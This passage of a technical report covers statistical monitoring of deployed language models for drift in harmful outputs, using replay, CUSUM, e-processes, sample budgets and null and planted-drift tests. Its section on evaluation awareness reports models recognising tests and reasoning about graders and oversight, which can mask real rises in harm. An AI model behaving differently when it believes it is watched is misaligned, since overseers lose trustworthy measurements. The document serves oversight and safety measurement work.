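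Tools pose another difficulty, because a web page or a file may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an untested model act on live systems would be dangerous. For about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own employees, Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to tell the real continuation from the simulated one. It mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra material and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI has kept using the method for coding agents. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, in which GPT-6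 Astra raised about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outsiders have no access to production conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent production data, and they identified which of two models would do better 64% of the time. An outside group could use this method to look for large differences between models, but not for a 20% rise.

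### Test prompts that the model recognises

A fixed set of test prompts is simpler than replay and also keeps traffic constant, but a model may recognise the test and behave differently. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete conversations and judge whether each was a test or ordinary use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of conversations from six groups of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of production conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the production conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

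A model may recognise a test when asked without acting on it, so a separate monitor checked the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out an answer, for reasoning about graders or oversight. It found such reasoning in 62% to 76% of conversations from alignment tests, which look for deception and cheating, compared with 0.12% in production and 0.08% in replay. The monitor also rated the reasoning's effect on the model's decisions as far stronger in the alignment tests.

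A model's awareness of being tested can hide the direction of a change in its harmful-output rate if that awareness differs between versions. This would not happen if awareness lowered the measured rate by the same proportion every time. Suppose a model produces harmful outputs on 1% of the test prompts it treats as real and 0.2% of those it treats as a test, and that it treats half of them as a test. The measured rate is 0.6%. An update then raises both rates by 20%, to 1.2% and 0.24%, but the new model treats three quarters of the prompts as a test. The measured rate falls by 20%, to 0.48%, while real users receive 20% more harmful outputs.

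Evaluation awareness appears to be rising. OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) already cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and should be read alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

Replay seems to avoid most of this problem, but the detection figures come from replaying GPT-5.2 on its own conversations. They do not show whether a new model would detect that another model wrote the earlier turns. An operator can check this by running the same detection test on each new version.

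Fixed prompts are still necessary for harms that almost never occur in ordinary conversations. OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and a test of whether a model gives weapons instructions has to include requests for them.

### Faults that affect only some requests

The serving system can change a model's behaviour even if the model's weights and the users' prompts stay the same. In April 2024, after users complained that Claude 3 had got worse, Jason Clinton of Anthropic said that every server loaded the same unchanging model file. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen", Clinton wrote (quoted in Willison, 2024). The three faults of August and September 2025 arose outside the model file, in the routing of requests, the configuration of servers and the compiler, which translates the model's program into instructions for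 the chips.

The routing fault shows how hard a partial failure is to see in an average. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) reports that on August 5 the system began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change made the fault much more common from August 29. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, as InfoQ reports. Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), states that the problem ended on September 4 and that detailed reports from users helped to find it.

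If a fault affects a share f of requests and raises their harmful-output rate by δ, the overall rate rises by only fδ. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of that rise, so it grows by a factor of 1/f², or 39 when f = 16%. The following figures are for a fault that raises the rate from 1% to 1.2% on the requests it affects, with a known baseline.

| Share of requests affected | Overall harmful-output rate | Factor | Samples |
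|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2% | 1 | 15,300 |
| 16% | 1.032% | 39 | 598,000 |
| 0.8% | 1.0016% | 15,600 | 239 million |

If a fault affected 0.8% of requests, detecting it would take about 9.6 million samples, even if it doubled the rate on those requests. Averaging over a longer period does not help if it includes days on which the fault was rare. Over the 30 days from August 5 to September 4, the average share of requests affected was below 4%, so the factor was above 600. These faults lowered answer quality, and the reports do not mention harmful outputs, but the same arithmetic applies.

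The share affected also depended on how people reached the model. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong server. On Amazon's cloud service the fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's less than 0.0004%. A monitor sending test prompts through either service would have had almost no chance of noticing. McAllister also describes the routing as "sticky", meaning that after one request went to a wrong server, later requests in the exchange usually did too. This made the affected outputs correlated, so the size of a sample of whole conversations would have had to be multiplied by a design effect as well as the factor for dilution.

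Anthropic's own evaluations missed the degradation, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to the company's account, which Willison quotes in *Anthropic* (2025). Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. McAllister reports that Anthropic planned to use more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the production system. A replay on separate test servers cannot replace these continuous runs.

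The operator can avoid most of the dilution by recording which servers, hardware and software version handled each request, then comparing groups of requests. Suppose there are ten groups of equal size and a fault raises the harmful-output rate from 1% to 1.2% in one of them. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the operator tests each group against the other nine at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. This takes about 32,000 labels per group, or 320,000 in total, compared with 1.53 million for a test of the overall rate. Because all the groups come from the same week, shifts in traffic that affect them equally cancel out. If the system routes different kinds of prompt to different servers, the shifts don't cancel unless the operator first reweights the groups to a common mix of prompts.

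Comparing groups works only if the operator has recorded the feature that determines who is affected. One of the faults in spring 2026 began when Anthropic tried to speed up coding sessions that users had left idle for more than an hour. The system was supposed to discard the model's earlier reasoning once, when the user returned, but it discarded it again on every later turn. Because the fault depended on the user's behaviour and not on the server, neither comparing hardware platforms nor sending test prompts in a fresh session would have revealed it. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test missed it, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

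## Checking continuously instead of once

The sample sizes so far are for a single test, but an operator who monitors a deployed model tests it repeatedly. Suppose the operator labels a fresh sample every day and runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the model never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 30% after a week (1 − 0.95⁷) and 79% after 30 days. Over a year, the operator can expect about 18 false alarms.

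Keeping all the old labels and testing the growing total makes the risk of a false alarm grow more slowly, but it still grows. With equal daily samples, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 5% on the first day to 8% by the second and about 17% by the tenth, and a false alarm is certain if the tests go on forever. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show the effect by simulation in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They drew up to 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes and recalculated a lower confidence limit as the outcomes arrived. Each individual limit was wrong about 10% of the time, but the share of runs with at least one wrong limit quickly rose above 10%.

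Tracking several kinds of harm further increases the chance of a false alarm. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories in ChatGPT. If 20 categories are independent and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, a single round of tests has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Daily rounds would produce an average of one false alarm a day.

### What the corrections cost

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the tests are correlated. The figures below are for detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2% with 80% power and a known baseline.

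| Tests that share the 5% | False-alarm rate of each test | Samples per test |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 5% | 15,300 |
| 20 categories, tested once | 0.25% | 32,900 |
| One category, tested daily for a year | 0.014% | 49,700 |
| 20 categories, tested daily for a year | 0.0007% | 66,700 |

Running 7,300 tests instead of one requires each sample to be only 4.4 times as large. The operator can also grade the same outputs for all 20 categories. For a rare harm, correcting for 20 categories raises the expected number of harmful outputs needed from 155 to about 330.

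Bonferroni needs a fixed number of tests, but monitoring may have no end date, in which case the operator has to divide the 5% among infinitely many tests. Podkopaev and Ramdas compare two ways to do this. One gives each test half the allowance of the test before it, and the other gives the i-th test a share proportional to 1/i². By the 30th test, the halving rule would require about 133,000 samples in the running example and the 1/i² rule about 58,000. In their simulation, the lower limit under the halving rule stopped getting tighter as data accumulated. Both rules are also stricter than necessary because they don't account for the overlap in data between successive tests.

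A test designed for repeated checking can need fewer samples than a fixed-size test. In Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, the operator updates the log-likelihood ratio after every label and stops when it reaches an upper or lower limit. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the limits are log(0.80/0.05) = 2.77 and log(0.20/0.95) = −1.56. The test then takes about 10,000 labels on average if the rate has risen to 1.2% and 7,500 if it is still 1%, compared with 15,300 for the fixed sample. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries* that, for i.i.d. samples, no test with the same error rates has a smaller average sample size under either hypothesis. The test suits a check after a known update, when any drift would be present from the first label.

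### Detecting a change at an unknown time

Drift can also begin without warning, after months of normal outputs. A running total of the log-likelihood ratio would by then be far below zero, and new evidence of harm would take a long time to bring it back. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) procedure, which E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero. For a yes-or-no label it has five steps:

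1. Choose a baseline rate and a raised rate to detect, such as 1% and 1.2%.
2. Start the sum at zero.
3. Add log 1.2 = 0.182 for each harmful output, and subtract 0.00202 for each harmless one.
4. If the sum falls below zero, reset it to zero.
5. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold.

Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, describe an equivalent version that is easier to picture. If every step is divided by 0.184, a harmful output adds 0.989 to the sum and a harmless one subtracts 0.011. About 90 harmless outputs therefore cancel one harmful output. At a rate of 1%, the sum tends to fall by one for every 1,030 outputs and keeps returning to zero. At 1.2%, it tends to rise by one for every 970 outputs.

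Hospital monitoring uses the same method. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a CUSUM that records whether each patient had a bad outcome within a set number of days. A risk-adjusted version gives each patient their own expected failure rate. An operator could give each type of prompt its own baseline rate, so that a change in the mix of prompts would not raise the sum by itself.

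A CUSUM that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so its false-alarm rate in the earlier sense is 100%. Statisticians instead use the average run length, which is the average number of samples before a false alarm when nothing changes, and the detection delay, which is the average number of samples between a change and the alarm. Raising the threshold increases both.

### Lorden's lower bound

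Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, studied how short the delay can be for a given average run length. Lorden measured the delay in the worst case, when the outputs just before the change happen to be the least helpful ones for detecting it. For long run lengths, the minimum delay is approximately

log(average run length) / KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount that one output adds to the log-likelihood ratio after the change:

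KL = p1 log(p1/p0) + (1−p1) log((1−p1)/(1−p0))

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the bound intuitively. A detector has to accumulate log(average run length) units of evidence before it stops, and each output after the change adds KL units on average. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) reports that Lai later derived the same bound for a less pessimistic measure of delay.

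When the drift is small, KL is close to δ²/(2p0(1−p0)), which is half the squared drift times the Fisher information. This is the quantity that governed a single test under LAN. Lorden's formula then becomes

delay ≈ 2 log(average run length) × p0(1−p0)/δ²

For one false alarm per million samples, 2 log(1,000,000) is 27.6, which replaces the 6.18 in the single-test formula. The result is about 68,000 samples for a rise from 1% to 1.2%. Using the exact KL divergence, 0.00019, gives about 73,000.

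Detection can take far fewer than 70,000 samples, though. The bound holds for a fixed drift as the run length goes to infinity, and a million samples is too short a run for it to be accurate when the drift is this small. Each output supplies so little evidence that a million of them contain only about 180 separate chances for a false alarm (1,000,000 × 0.00018, the divergence in the other direction). The log-scale threshold can therefore be about log 180 = 5.2 instead of log 1,000,000 = 13.8. By a standard approximation, a CUSUM tuned this way detects the rise after about 22,000 samples. With a threshold of 13.8, it would take about 68,000 samples but raise a false alarm only once in roughly 6 billion.

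| Average run length | Delay by Lorden's formula | Delay of a CUSUM tuned to that run length |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 61,000 | 11,000 |
| 1 million | 73,000 | 22,000 |
| 10 million | 85,000 | 34,000 |
| 1 billion | 109,000 | 58,000 |

The CUSUM delays are the minimum here. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) notes that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure when the operator knows both rates. Lorden's formula still correctly predicts that each tenfold increase in the run length, which makes false alarms rarer, adds about 12,000 samples to the delay. With 20 categories at the same 1% baseline, keeping the overall run length at a million requires a run length of about 20 million for each category, which raises the delay from 22,000 to 38,000 samples.

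The 22,000 samples are more than the 15,300 needed for a single test, partly because the single test allows more false alarms. Repeated on successive batches of 15,300, it would raise a false alarm every 306,000 samples on average. Reducing that to one every million samples requires batches of about 20,600. The average delay would then be about 28,000 samples, because drift usually begins partway through a batch and the test misses it one time in five even on a full batch. The CUSUM is faster because it checks every possible starting point for the change.

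Some operators may prefer to limit the chance of any false alarm during a fixed period. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) derives a lower bound for this case. For a small drift, its measure of evidence per output is close to δ²/(p0(1−p0)), which again contains the Fisher information. For a 5% chance of a false alarm in a million samples and an 80% chance of detecting drift in time, the bound is about 41,000 samples. This bound, too, is accurate only for long periods.

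### When the CUSUM has the wrong baseline

CUSUM is optimal only if the baseline is known. Ross and colleagues tested this with a rise from 10% to 20% and an average run length, the average wait for a false alarm, of about 500 observations. A correctly designed CUSUM took 44 observations to detect the rise. One designed for a rise from 20% to 30% took 497, about as long as the wait for a false alarm. Their own method, which learns the baseline during monitoring, took 163 observations if the change came after 50 observations and 56 if it came after 300.

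An error in the other direction causes false alarms. If the true baseline in the running example is 1.1% instead of 1%, the CUSUM raises a false alarm about every 70,000 samples instead of every million. A baseline estimated from 9,900 labels has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, the same size as this error. Misjudging the size of the rise matters less. The same CUSUM, tuned for a rise to 1.2%, detects a rise to 2% after about 3,000 samples. It detects a rise to 1.1% after about 70,000, compared with 61,000 for a CUSUM designed for that rise.

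### Betting against the hypothesis of no change

An e-process measures evidence by the money held by an imaginary gambler who bets that the rate has risen. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets on each output before seeing its label. The odds are fair if the rate is still at its baseline, so in that case no betting strategy can be expected to make a profit. In the running example, a good bet multiplies the money by 1.2 if the output is harmful and by 0.998 if it is harmless. At the baseline rate of 1%, the average factor is 0.01 × 1.2 + 0.99 × 0.998 ≈ 1. If the rate has risen, the money tends to grow.

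By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α is at most α if the odds are fair. An operator who raises an alarm at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. This limit applies across all checks combined, so the operator can check after every label, stop early or collect more data than planned. An ordinary test limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% only at a sample size chosen in advance.

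With these bets, the gambler's money equals the likelihood ratio. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026), which uses e-processes to flag AI agents that are failing at a task, proves that no other e-process has a logarithm that grows faster on average. The logarithm of the money grows by KL per output on average, so the Fisher information limits this method as well. If the drift is present from the first output, the money reaches 20 units after about 16,000 outputs on average. An 80% chance of an alarm takes about 23,000 outputs, roughly 50% more than the 15,300 needed for a single test, because this method allows stopping at any time.

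A single gambler is slow to detect drift that begins late. After 100,000 unchanged outputs, the gambler typically has less than a ten-millionth of a unit left, and getting back to 20 units would take about 110,000 outputs at the raised rate. Shin and colleagues solve this with an e-detector, which starts a new gambler with 1 unit at every output. The operator adds up all the gamblers' money and raises an alarm when the total reaches, say, a million units.

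This controls false alarms because, if nothing has changed, fair bets keep the expected total equal to the number of gamblers, which is the number of outputs so far. The total is at least a million when the alarm sounds, so on average at least a million outputs must pass before a false alarm. In the running example, the detection delay is roughly 25,000 outputs, close to the tuned CUSUM's. Tracking only the richest gambler instead of the total gives the CUSUM itself, but Shin and colleagues warn that the same threshold may be very conservative in that case.

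The gamblers can divide their money among bets designed for several sizes of drift, so the operator does not have to guess one size. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the number of bets needed depends on the threshold and on the gap between the old and new distributions.

Shin and colleagues require the bets to be fair or unfavourable at every step, given everything that came before, but they do not assume i.i.d. samples. For harm labels, this means that while the model is unchanged, the chance of harm in the next output must never exceed the baseline. A conversation that has already turned harmful breaks this condition, and so does a week of unusually risky traffic. An operator can address the first problem by betting on the harmful share of each whole conversation, using the version of the method for quantities between 0 and 1. The operator can address the second by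 setting the baseline at the highest rate expected in normal weeks, but the detector will then miss rises that stay below it.

Ram and Ramdas (2026) extend Lorden's bound to such quantities in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*. They assume only that the average before the change is below a stated limit, and replace KL with the smallest KL divergence of the post-change distribution from any distribution that meets this condition. They also show that a detector can attain the bound. For a yes-or-no label, this smallest divergence equals the original KL, so knowing only an upper limit on the old rate does not raise the bound.

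### A betting test on altered language models

Richter and colleagues built their test of toxicity scores as an e-process. A neural network learns to tell the two models apart, training only on earlier batches of 100 prompts. It turns each score into a value φ between −½ and ½. Each prompt multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score). If the two models have the same distribution of scores, the average factor is 1 whatever the network has learned, so Ville's inequality applies.

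To create changed models, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B on 50,000 instructions paired with unsafe answers. They saved ten checkpoints (intermediate versions) of each model and tested every checkpoint 48 times. The detection rate of almost 80% within 2,000 samples is for the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the original. The test needed fewer samples for checkpoints that had changed more. Results for the other two models were similar.

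The false-alarm rate below 5% comes from comparing each original model with itself in 24 runs of 4,000 samples, so it means at most one false alarm per model. One false alarm in 24 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%, so the mathematical guarantee is better evidence for the 5% limit than the experiment.

Richter and colleagues deliberately removed the models' safety training, so these drifts are not small. For a small change, the gambler's money grows at a rate proportional to the square of the change, so detecting a change a tenth as large would take roughly 100 times as many samples.

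The version of the test that tolerates small differences is less well supported. In two cases it raised three false alarms in 24 runs. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would raise at least three about 12% of the time, so the result could be chance. Choosing the tolerance is a bigger problem, because it requires estimating the distance between two models' scores. For the later checkpoints, the estimates kept growing as the network was trained on more data, up to the full dataset, so the operator cannot be sure how large a difference a given tolerance allows.

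### Monitoring live traffic

Richter and colleagues avoid shifts in traffic by sending both models the same prompts. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead track the average harm, or risk, in live use. They calculate an upper confidence limit on the old risk from a fixed labelled sample. As labels arrive, they update a lower limit on the new risk, which stays valid however often the operator checks. The alarm goes off when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance.

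This method no longer requires live outputs to come from one fixed distribution. It still needs independent outputs, correct labels, a harm score with a maximum value and an i.i.d. baseline sample. In one simulation with 1,000 baseline labels, the uncertainty in the baseline error rate alone was about 2.5 percentage points, over ten times the drift in the running example. When conditions vary over time, the method tracks the average since monitoring began, which hides late changes.

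*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) extends risk tracking by combining human labels with automatic ones, which addresses the cost of labelling.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses changes in traffic. It scores how unusual each new case is, then ranks that score against those of earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and a gambler betting on the next rank cannot expect to profit. When the inputs shift mildly, the method reweights the earlier cases to match the new mix. A second gambler bets only on changes in the inputs. If the first gambler wins and the second doesn't, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If both win, the inputs have shifted too far for reweighting to work.

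On three tabular datasets, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, *WATCH* detected harmful changes after 116 to 190 cases on average, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test took 537 to 803. The advantage was much smaller when both methods were set to average 20,000 cases before a false alarm. *WATCH* then took 102 to 156 cases and the sequential test took 111 to 193, with no advantage for *WATCH* on one of the datasets.

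Prinster and colleagues tested *WATCH* on tabular and image data, not on language models. The method doesn't require the mix of inputs to stay the same, but it needs labels and an accurate estimate of how the mix has changed. That estimate is harder to get for free-form prompts than for a table of patients' ages. The theory also requires that the next case not depend on the order of earlier cases, though it may depend on which cases came before. Early versions of the paper left out this condition by mistake. Separate conversations may satisfy it, but the turns of one conversation generally don't.

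Xie argues that deployed language models routinely violate such conditions, because users adapt their prompts to earlier replies and tools feed results back into the conversation. Xie proposes monitoring whole interactions, including the user's feedback. The detector would look for a change in how each interaction's score depends on the past, instead of a change in a fixed distribution. The article is a short discussion without experiments, so it does not show how many interactions such a detector would need to find a small rise in harm.

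## Building the full sample budget and testing the monitor

An operator planning a real check has to combine the corrections. Suppose the operator wants to know whether any of 20 kinds of harm, each with a baseline rate of 1%, has become more common since the assistant's latest update. An automatic grader labels five turns from each conversation sampled before and after the update. The table starts from the LAN limit for detecting a rise to 1.2% and adds one complication at a time, keeping the power at 80% and the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

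| Complication | Factor | Labels per group |
|---|---|---|
| None: independent samples, correct labels, known baseline | | 15,300 |
| The baseline comes from an earlier sample of equal size | 2 | 30,600 |
| Turns from the same conversation have a correlation of 0.1 | 1.4 | 42,800 |
| The grader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity | 2.36 | 101,000 |
| The operator tests 20 categories | 2.15 | 218,000 |

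Each group needs about fourteen times the LAN limit, for a total of 436,000 labels across both groups. Williams and colleagues' study included 1.3 million conversations, so a large provider with an automatic grader can manage this.

But a 1% baseline is high for a single category in everyday traffic. If 10 in 100,000 outputs were harmful, about 99% of this grader's flags would be false positives, and detecting a rise from 10 to 12 would take roughly a billion labels per group.

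### Which figures to choose and which to measure

The operator can choose some of these factors. An operator who cares about only one category needs 101,000 labels per group. Labelling one turn per conversation removes the factor of 1.4 and reduces the total for 20 categories to 156,000 labels, but requires 156,000 conversations instead of 43,600. Testing every day for a year, instead of once after an update, raises the last factor from 2.15 to 4.4 and the size of each sample to about 442,000.

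The correlation and the grader's error rates are assumptions that the operator has to replace with measurements. The total is sensitive to both:

- If the specificity is 98% instead of 99%, each group needs 337,000 labels.
- With 25 turns per conversation and the same correlation, each group needs 530,000.
- If a few automated campaigns produce most of the harm, as in the earlier example with a design effect of 150, each group needs about 23 million.

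A small validation set is not enough to estimate specificity precisely. After people have checked 1,000 harmless outputs, an estimate of 99% still has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points.

Multiplying the factors also means assuming that the grader's flags are as strongly correlated within a conversation as the harmful outputs are. If the grader errs independently on each turn, its errors weaken the correlation, and 182,000 labels per group are enough. If it misreads whole conversations, wrongly flagging either all or none of the harmless turns in each, about 509,000 are needed. The operator should therefore calculate the design effect from the flags, using the clustered standard errors described earlier.

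### Errors that more labels do not reduce

The sample budget covers only random error. Suppose the grader's false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.1% between the two periods. With 218,000 labels per group, the test for each category would raise a false alarm about 22% of the time instead of the intended 0.25%. More labels would raise that rate further. The remedy is to freeze the grader or regrade both sets of outputs together.

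Changes in traffic set a minimum length for a before-and-after comparison. If the harmful-output rate of an unchanged model typically varies by 20% from week to week, the operator needs data from at least 27 weeks before the update and 27 weeks after it, however many outputs the grader labels each week. The operator can avoid this wait by running both versions in the same week on randomly assigned users, or by replaying the same conversations through both.

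No sample size can reveal drift that does not appear under the conditions being sampled. The operator may miss it by testing through the wrong interface, with the wrong system prompt, or with the model's reasoning on when users have it off.

### Simulating the whole test

The budget is a chain of approximations, so the operator should check it by simulation before paying for the labels. Arnold, Hogan and colleagues (2011), in *Simulation methods to estimate design power*, recommend this for complex designs that have no standard power formula. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, a tutorial, breaks the method into three steps: simulate new data sets, test each one, and count the share of significant results. For the monitor in the example, the procedure could look like this:

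1. Draw whole conversations at random from the unchanged model's logs to form a "before" group and an "after" group.
2. Raise the harmful-output rate in the "after" group to 1.2% in one category, keeping the correlation within conversations realistic.
3. Apply the grader's measured error rates to every output.
4. Run the complete test, including the correction for 20 categories.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the test detects the rise.

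With 1,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The sk-power library from Basile and colleagues is meant for this kind of simulation. If the grader's errors were independent between turns, the simulated power would be about 88% with 218,000 labels, and the operator could reduce the sample.

The result depends on the assumptions that go into it. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) took its assumptions from a pilot of 386 attempts to mislead a judge by altering statements. It fitted a multilevel model, which separates the variation between groups from the variation within them, and simulated 1,000 data sets for each candidate sample size. The simulations used a significance level of 5%, but the final analyses used 1%. A two-sided test with 80% power at the 5% level has only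 about 59% power at the 1% level, so a simulation has to apply the rule that the operator will use.

A pilot is a poor guide to the size of the effect. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) planned its main experiments from pilots of up to 100 items. One model showed a gap of 8.8 percentage points, which required about 400 items to detect, and another showed a gap of 1.6 points, which required more than 5,000. But the 95% interval for the larger gap ran from −1.5 to 19.1 points. A gap at the top of that range would have required only about 85 items, and the range also included zero, so there may have been no gap to detect. An operator should use a pilot to estimate the noise, but should choose the drift to detect based on how large a rise would matter.

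A study with too little power can also mislead when it does find an effect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) reported that underpowered experiments were widespread in language processing, and that significant improvements in small samples are likely to exaggerate or reverse the true effect. The first test in the running example would exaggerate a small rise. It raises an alarm at 16 harmful outputs out of 1,000, so the observed rate is at least 1.6% whenever there is an alarm. If the true rate has risen from 1% to 1.2%, the observed rise is at least three times the true one.

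### Null runs

A simulation contains only the problems that the operator thought to include. A null run uses the real monitor to compare an unchanged model with itself, so any alarm is false. Companies that test changes to websites and apps call this an A/A test, and Microsoft's *p-Values for Your p-Values* describes a simulated version that checks whether a metric gives trustworthy results.

An operator can simulate null runs by repeatedly splitting one model's stored labels into two random groups and running the test on them. The split has to keep all the outputs from a conversation or user together. Otherwise, both groups get a share of every long harmful conversation, and the null runs will look fine even if the test ignores correlation. By the rule of three, showing that a category's false-alarm rate is below 0.25% takes about 1,200 independent runs without an alarm.

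*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* used 1,000 null comparisons for each of five models. It processed the test prompts in batches with randomly chosen user prompts to reproduce the small variations that other requests on a server cause. Without this traffic, the null runs would have made the method look more precise than it is in use.

Null runs can also test the software around the model. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, used two kinds of null run. One compared two ordinary samples from the same model. The other generated replies by speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them. In theory, these replies have exactly the same distribution as the full model's, so any difference beyond chance and rounding error indicates a software fault. During development,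 this check caught two defects that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

A null run can reveal only the kinds of variation its samples include. Randomly splitting one week's data from one server, for example, cannot reveal variation between weeks or servers. In Kaplan's later work on drift, the share of acceptable answers from an unmodified model differed by up to about 3 percentage points between servers, although repeated samples from the same server differed no more than expected by chance. An operator should therefore run some null comparisons across different weeks, servers and software versions.

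A null run also cannot show whether the grader will score a changed model without bias. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a constructed case in which new instructions shortened a model's feedback and improved it by 1.5 points on a 25-point scale. The grader was biased towards long answers, so its scores showed almost no change (−0.08 points). Its agreement with human scores was 0.83 out of 1, which most researchers would consider very good. It would also have passed a null run, because two samples from the same version have the same typical length. A correction based on 15 human-labelled items per version recovered a gain of 1.43 points.

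The same bias can make a difference appear where none exists. In one of Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no labels, a grader with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.81 produced false positives in about 37% of tests, compared with a nominal false-positive rate of 5%.

### Planted drift

The operator can test whether the monitor detects real changes by adding a known increase in the harmful-output rate. The simplest way is to take outputs from an unchanged model and replace about one in 495 with an output that people have confirmed is harmful. This raises the rate from 1% to 1.2% and takes about 440 replacements in a sample of 218,000. The monitor then processes the altered sample as usual, with nothing marking the planted outputs.

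The planted outputs have to resemble the harm the operator expects. Blatant examples would make the grader look better than it is, and scattering the planted outputs evenly would hide the effect of correlation. The test also needs many runs, because if the monitor detects the planted rise in 40 of 50, the 95% interval for its power still extends from 66% to 90%.

To test how the monitor responds to a model that has changed as a whole, which replacing outputs doesn't do, the operator can alter the model itself by different amounts. *Log Probability Tracking* made 58 altered versions of each model, with sizes of alteration that mostly went up in powers of two, and this showed where each detection method stopped working. When weights were deleted, log-probability tracking reliably detected the loss of one weight in 1,024. A set of algebra questions reliably detected the change only when at least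 one in 16 was lost, and model equality testing only when at least half were.

These figures measure the size of the alteration, not the extra harm it causes. An operator who deletes one weight in 1,024 knows that the model has changed, but not how much its harmful-output rate should rise. Earlier measurements of the same alteration are an imperfect guide. Kaplan's study of inference optimizations included two shortcuts that had previously lowered quality by 0.59 and 1.05 points on a seven-point scale. In the new study they lowered it by 1.07 and 1.67 points, because that study used random sampling and added harder problems. The monitor detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but the operator could not have used the earlier figures to check whether it measured their size accurately.

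The operator should test the complete monitor as well as its parts. Arawjo first checked each statistical method separately, then ran 717,600 simulated analyses through the finished software, because methods that work individually can fail in combination. A complete test of a drift monitor would include conversation sampling, the grader, the corrections and the alarm rule.

### Kaplan's drift instrument

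Kaplan's October 2026 drift instrument combines null runs, planted changes and a stated minimum detectable drift. The two small open models it uses are Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it replies, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which always replies directly. To make them drift, Kaplan fine-tuned both on 6,000 medical questions with answers, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100% while keeping the questions and the amount of training the same. Each comparison used the version trained only on correct advice as the reference, so the difference showed the effect of the harmful content rather than of fine-tuning in general.

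The main test measures self-interest with 30 questions about whether the model would decline resources, access or influence that its task doesn't require. Each question comes in six paraphrases, and each model answered every paraphrase twice. Another large model classified the answers as aligned or not. A second set of 30 questions tests whether the model accepts being stopped or modified, and a third set has 35 harmful requests without paraphrases.

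For the null test, Kaplan compared the two answers to each paraphrase across 40 combinations of model, training and settings. On self-interest, the share of aligned answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two samples, but the differences went in both directions and averaged only 0.6 points. If the answers were independent, the difference would have a standard deviation of 2.3 points at an aligned rate of 95% and 3.8 points at 85%, so 3 points is about what one would expect. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, which is the expected number. With so few comparisons, however, 2 false alarms are compatible with a true rate as high as 17%.

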